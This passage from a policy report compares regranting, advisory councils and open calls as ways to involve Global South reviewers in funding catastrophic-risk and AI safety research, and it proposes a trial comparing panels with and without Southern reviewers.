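**Regranting** means giving someone else a budget to make grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets about 40 people, whom it calls Speculators, each approve roughly $400,000 to $500,000 in quick grants. One Speculator in Nairobi would control almost half as much money as Southern organisations received in the whole sample of 88 grants. This is close to what Arnstein called delegated power, although the donor can decline to renew the budget. A regrantor may also favour friends, as World Bank board members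 seem to have favoured their own countries. The case for regranting to the South is that local people would notice projects that other grantmakers might miss. That case could hold even if Coefficient Giving is right to doubt that moving grantmakers from its own payroll to another organisation's saves much.

Funders give up the least power when they use advisory councils. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's organisers consulted a panel of nine outside organisations about 30 to 35 disputed grants. They later said that the panel could only give opinions, and that earlier messages had wrongly described it as able to approve or veto grants. The four members they have named are all American. A Global South council on the same terms would be consulted at best.

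**Open calls** let people apply for money from funders who don't know them. In 2025 a call for technical AI safety proposals helped Coefficient more than triple its spending in that area, from $46 million to $157 million, so calls can work on a large scale. But the same people still choose who gets funded, and applicants who write in a second language and have never met anyone in the field are at a large disadvantage. A smaller fund for research on keeping AI systems correctable gave money to eight of the more than 100 people who applied in its first round.

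Regranting seems the most promising of these for reaching new people, particularly if funders advertise the regrantor posts and publish the grants. Open calls and Southern reviewers would work better together than separately, since a call brings in unfamiliar applicants and a local reviewer can tell which are good.

### Speed and quality

Involving more people in funding decisions has not consistently made them faster or slower. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed its main 2026 round to applicants on 22 April and published recommendations on 30 September, 23 weeks later. Its organisers admitted that the process had caused "confusion and uncertainty" and delays. Lightcone Commons, which had fifteen evaluators, closed its first round on 23 August, and Manifund reports that at least one applicant knew the result by 1 November, ten weeks later. The slower fund had fewer reviewers, and its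 problems seem to have come from unclear rules about who could stop a grant.

Neither case shows whether Southern reviewers would choose better projects. No major funder of catastrophic risk research appears to have published a trial that gave the same applications to panels with and without Southern reviewers and compared the results. Such a trial would be fairly cheap. Lightcone Commons, which hopes to run a round every month, could send one batch of applications to a second panel in Nairobi or São Paulo, fund some of the projects on which the panels disagreed, and check on them a year or two later.
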